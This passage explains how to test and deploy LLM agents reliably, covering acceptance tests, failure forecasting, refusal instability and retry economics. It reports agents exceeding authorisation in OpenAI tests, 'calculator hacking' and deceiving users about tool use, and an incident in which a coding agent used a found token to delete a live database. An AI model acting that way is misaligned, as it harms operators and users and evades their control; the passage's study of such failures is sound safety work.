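Some commercial products do the extra work internally, so the user sends one question and sees one answer. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had several agents work on the same question in parallel and compare their results. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini 2.5 explored several ideas at once and could combine them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro also used parallel computation.

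A product may draw several answers from the model to produce the one the user sees. Suppose it makes 11 attempts at a question with two possible answers and returns the majority answer. As with Condorcet's jurors, voting raises a success rate of 60% for the model to 75% for the product, but lowers 40% to 25%. Testers can still measure the product's success rate on each question by repeating the request, but it differs from the model's own.

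The user also loses information, because a vote of six to five looks the same as a unanimous one. In the first case, sending the question three times and taking the majority of the three replies would be right about 85% of the time, while counting all 33 underlying votes would be right about 88% of the time.

Research methods can hide the same kind of work. Karan and Du call power sampling "single-shot" because it returns one text and uses only the model's own probabilities to choose it, although it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. MAKER made more than three million requests to produce one solution. A pass@1 score for such a system describes what a user gets from one request, but comparing it with the score of a single ordinary attempt doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget. A fairer comparison gives both systems the same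 number of tokens or amount of money, and lets the ordinary model use its share for repeated attempts and a vote.

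## Deciding whether one attempt can be trusted in use

A company that wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision has to decide how often the agent may fail, then check that it fails less often than that. It also needs to know how much harm a failure does, because some mistakes can easily be fixed by trying again and others are permanent.

### How many clean test runs are enough

An acceptance test has three steps:

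1. State the highest failure rate that is tolerable.
2. Calculate how many runs without a failure would rule out a higher rate.
3. Make that many runs on inputs drawn at random from real use, and accept the system only if none fails.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This *rule of three* uses the same calculation as for rare successes, where about 3/p attempts gave a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Here "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n would get through n runs without a failure only about 5% of the time.

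| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one may fail | Failures a day at 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 10 |

Showing that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. An agent that only just meets this standard would still fail about 100 times a day if it were used 100,000 times a day.

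To pass reliably, a system has to fail much less often than the limit allows. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time. If the test instead allowed one failure in 4,740 runs, a system with the 0.01% rate would pass 92% of the time.

The tester has to set the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. Suppose a developer changes the prompt after each failed test and tries again, but the changes don't affect the failure rate. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would then have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

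A small test can miss outcomes that happen fairly often. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to name words from their definitions, and counted a word as failed if it appeared in none of 21 attempts. They note that a word missing from 20 random attempts could still have about a 14% chance of appearing in any one attempt. When the models made 20 more attempts, they found 11.2% of the failed English words and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. Likewise, an agent that succeeds 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of about 14%.

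A published failure rate of zero is also stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. No failures in 50 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of 6%, and none in 3,000 with a true rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

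A user may care more about the next batch of work than about the long-run failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of no failures in the next n tasks, given the mix of tasks in real use. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, the chance of n more successes after m tasks without a failure is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will all succeed is about 50%, but the chance that the next 100,000 will is only about 3%.

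### Why real use can bring more failures

The rule of three assumes that each test run is an independent draw from real use. Repeating the same inputs breaks this assumption, because failures cluster on particular inputs. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. A test that runs 100 inputs 30 times each has 3,000 runs, but a 37% chance of including none of the bad inputs. If it includes none, the tester would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when it is actually 1%. A test of 3,000 different inputs would almost certainly find a failure.

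An agent's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Milletarì and Kundu give an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If users ask for the first task three times as often as the second, the agent's success rate in use is 35%, but a test with equal numbers of each would report 50%. More runs would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not correct it. Two companies that use the same model can therefore need different acceptance tests, a point that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes in its title.

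*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a release rule based on pass^k. For rules about safety and authority, every test case must succeed on all its repeated runs, while for ordinary quality only a set share of cases, such as 95%, must do so. Each failure in real use becomes a permanent test. This is a good way to stop old failures from returning, but past failures aren't a random sample of future inputs, so a company that also wants to estimate its failure rate needs a separate set of randomly chosen inputs.

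Recent conversations are one source of realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

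In one bad miss, the method predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved, and much less from changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed.

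### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a serious failure, a test with a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in real use will cause about a hundred such failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from how close each test query comes to causing a failure:

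1. For each query, they estimate the probability p that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the *elicitation probability*. It can be far below 1% and still be measurable, because the model's token probabilities give the chance of a specific answer directly.
2. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
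4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
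|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The total risk also depends on all the other queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a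 simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and they always drew their test queries from the same source as the queries that simulated real use.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a test set can lack a rare kind of input that later appears in use, so the line describes only the common inputs. In one of their experiments, a particularly effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a deployment of 891 would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

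Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates the tiny probability of a harmful answer to a single query. Its method samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give each one. This takes fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but someone still has to choose which queries to test.

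### Refusals that change between runs

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests often try each request only once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

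That figure has several causes. With greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of requests still received different labels across five runs, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some labels changed because the labelling model occasionally gave identical answers different labels. Many other changes involved partial help. Counting partial help as refusal reduced the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as full help reduced it to 17.8%.

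For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. The answers changed mostly on requests where the right response is less clear. For 89% of the requests that involved copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, but this was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, found that random sampling hardly affected its overall results. Both findings can be true, since a request that the model refuses in one run and helps with in the next can offset another that changes the opposite way. A single run may therefore estimate a model's overall refusal rate well and still be unreliable for any particular request. This matters when someone can try repeatedly, because they need the safeguard to fail only once. Larsen's results come from small models,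 so larger ones may be more consistent.

### When a failed attempt can be repeated

If failures do no harm and a check can detect them, a low success rate mainly adds cost. With free and perfect checks, the average cost per correct answer was c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt. If each check costs v, this becomes

(c + v) / p

The cost of checking can change which model is cheaper. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while another costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. With a free automatic check, a correct answer costs $0.20 on average from the first model and $1.11 from the second. If each check takes $5 worth of a person's time, the averages rise to $10.20 and $6.67, making the second model cheaper.

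A retry also requires some sign that the first attempt failed. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost model succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts at τ-bench's airline tasks, but it succeeded on all five attempts for only 8.0% of the tasks. In many of the failures, the model broke the airline's policy without causing an error message, so an operator would not have known to try again. The paper proposes a *deterministic gate*, a fixed program that checks certain actions before they happen and always blocks forbidden ones. The gate can enforce only the rules that someone has written down.

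### When an action cannot be undone

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software many car-rental businesses use. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists it as an agent from the company Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working on a task in a separate test environment. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave control of the whole account, and deleted a storage volume to try to fix an unrelated problem. Users could reverse deletions made through Railway's website within 48 hours, but the agent used a direct command that took effect immediately, with "no way to undo it". Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to such commands.

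No later attempt by the agent could have made up for that deletion. In such work, every run has to avoid the harmful action, so the relevant measure is closer to pass^k than to pass@k. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a destructive mistake, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is 63%.

Retrying can increase the risk of destructive failure. Suppose 69% of attempts succeed, 30% fail harmlessly and 1% destroy something. If the user retries after every harmless failure, 98.6% of tasks eventually succeed, but the share that end in destruction rises from 1% to 1.4%.

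Testing alone is rarely enough to show that such an agent is safe. If a run saves $5 of work and a destructive mistake costs $100,000, the agent is worth using only if it makes that mistake in fewer than one in 20,000 runs. Showing this would take about 60,000 runs without the mistake. The tests may also leave out the actions that can do damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates customer conversations before it releases a new agent. The simulation can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, but it replaces the tools that change records with imitations, so it doesn't test the real effects of those changes.

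It is usually easier to limit the damage a mistake can do. Railway's delay lets a person reverse a deletion that would otherwise be permanent, and a token limited to the test environment would have kept the agent out of the live database. Where neither is possible, a person can approve each irreversible action before it happens.

### A worked choice for one task

Suppose a company uses a model to turn suppliers' invoices into short records with an amount, an account number and a due date. The following figures are invented:

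- On 90% of invoices, the model succeeds 97% of the time and its errors are random slips.
- The other 10% are unclear. The model reads them correctly 30% of the time and otherwise makes the same misreading every time.
- An attempt costs $0.05.
- Automatic tests, such as whether the items add up to the total, cost almost nothing. They accept every correct record and reject 80% of the different wrong ones.
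- A person can review a record for $2 and corrects 95% of errors.
- An error that gets through costs $10 to put right later.

With the tests, the model makes up to five attempts, and a person takes over if the tests reject them all.

| Procedure | Wrong records | Cost of the procedure | Total cost per invoice, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.7% | $0.05 | $1.02 |
| Majority vote of nine | 9.0% | $0.45 | $1.35 |
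| Up to five attempts with tests | 2.0% | $0.09 | $0.29 |
| One attempt, then human review | 0.5% | $2.05 | $2.10 |

Retrying with tests is clearly the cheapest option. Voting removes nearly all random slips, but it lowers the success rate on unclear invoices from 30% to 10% because most votes go to the misreading. Most errors that remain after retrying with tests are misreadings that pass the tests. These affect 1.4% of all invoices, and more attempts would not remove them.

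The cost of an error has the greatest effect on the choice. If an error costs more than about $106, it is worth having a person review every record after the tests, which leaves 0.16% of records wrong. If a wrong account number led to an irreversible payment of $2,000, the tests and review together would cost about $5 per invoice, compared with about $40 for the tests alone.

If no useful tests exist, one attempt is cheapest for errors that cost up to about $22, and human review is cheapest above that. The vote can be cheapest only if the wrong readings of unclear invoices differ from each other. If they were spread evenly over ten different answers, the vote would get about 60% of unclear invoices right and would be cheapest for errors that cost between about $7 and $46. The company can check how much the wrong readings differ by having the model read a few hundred real invoices several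 times each.
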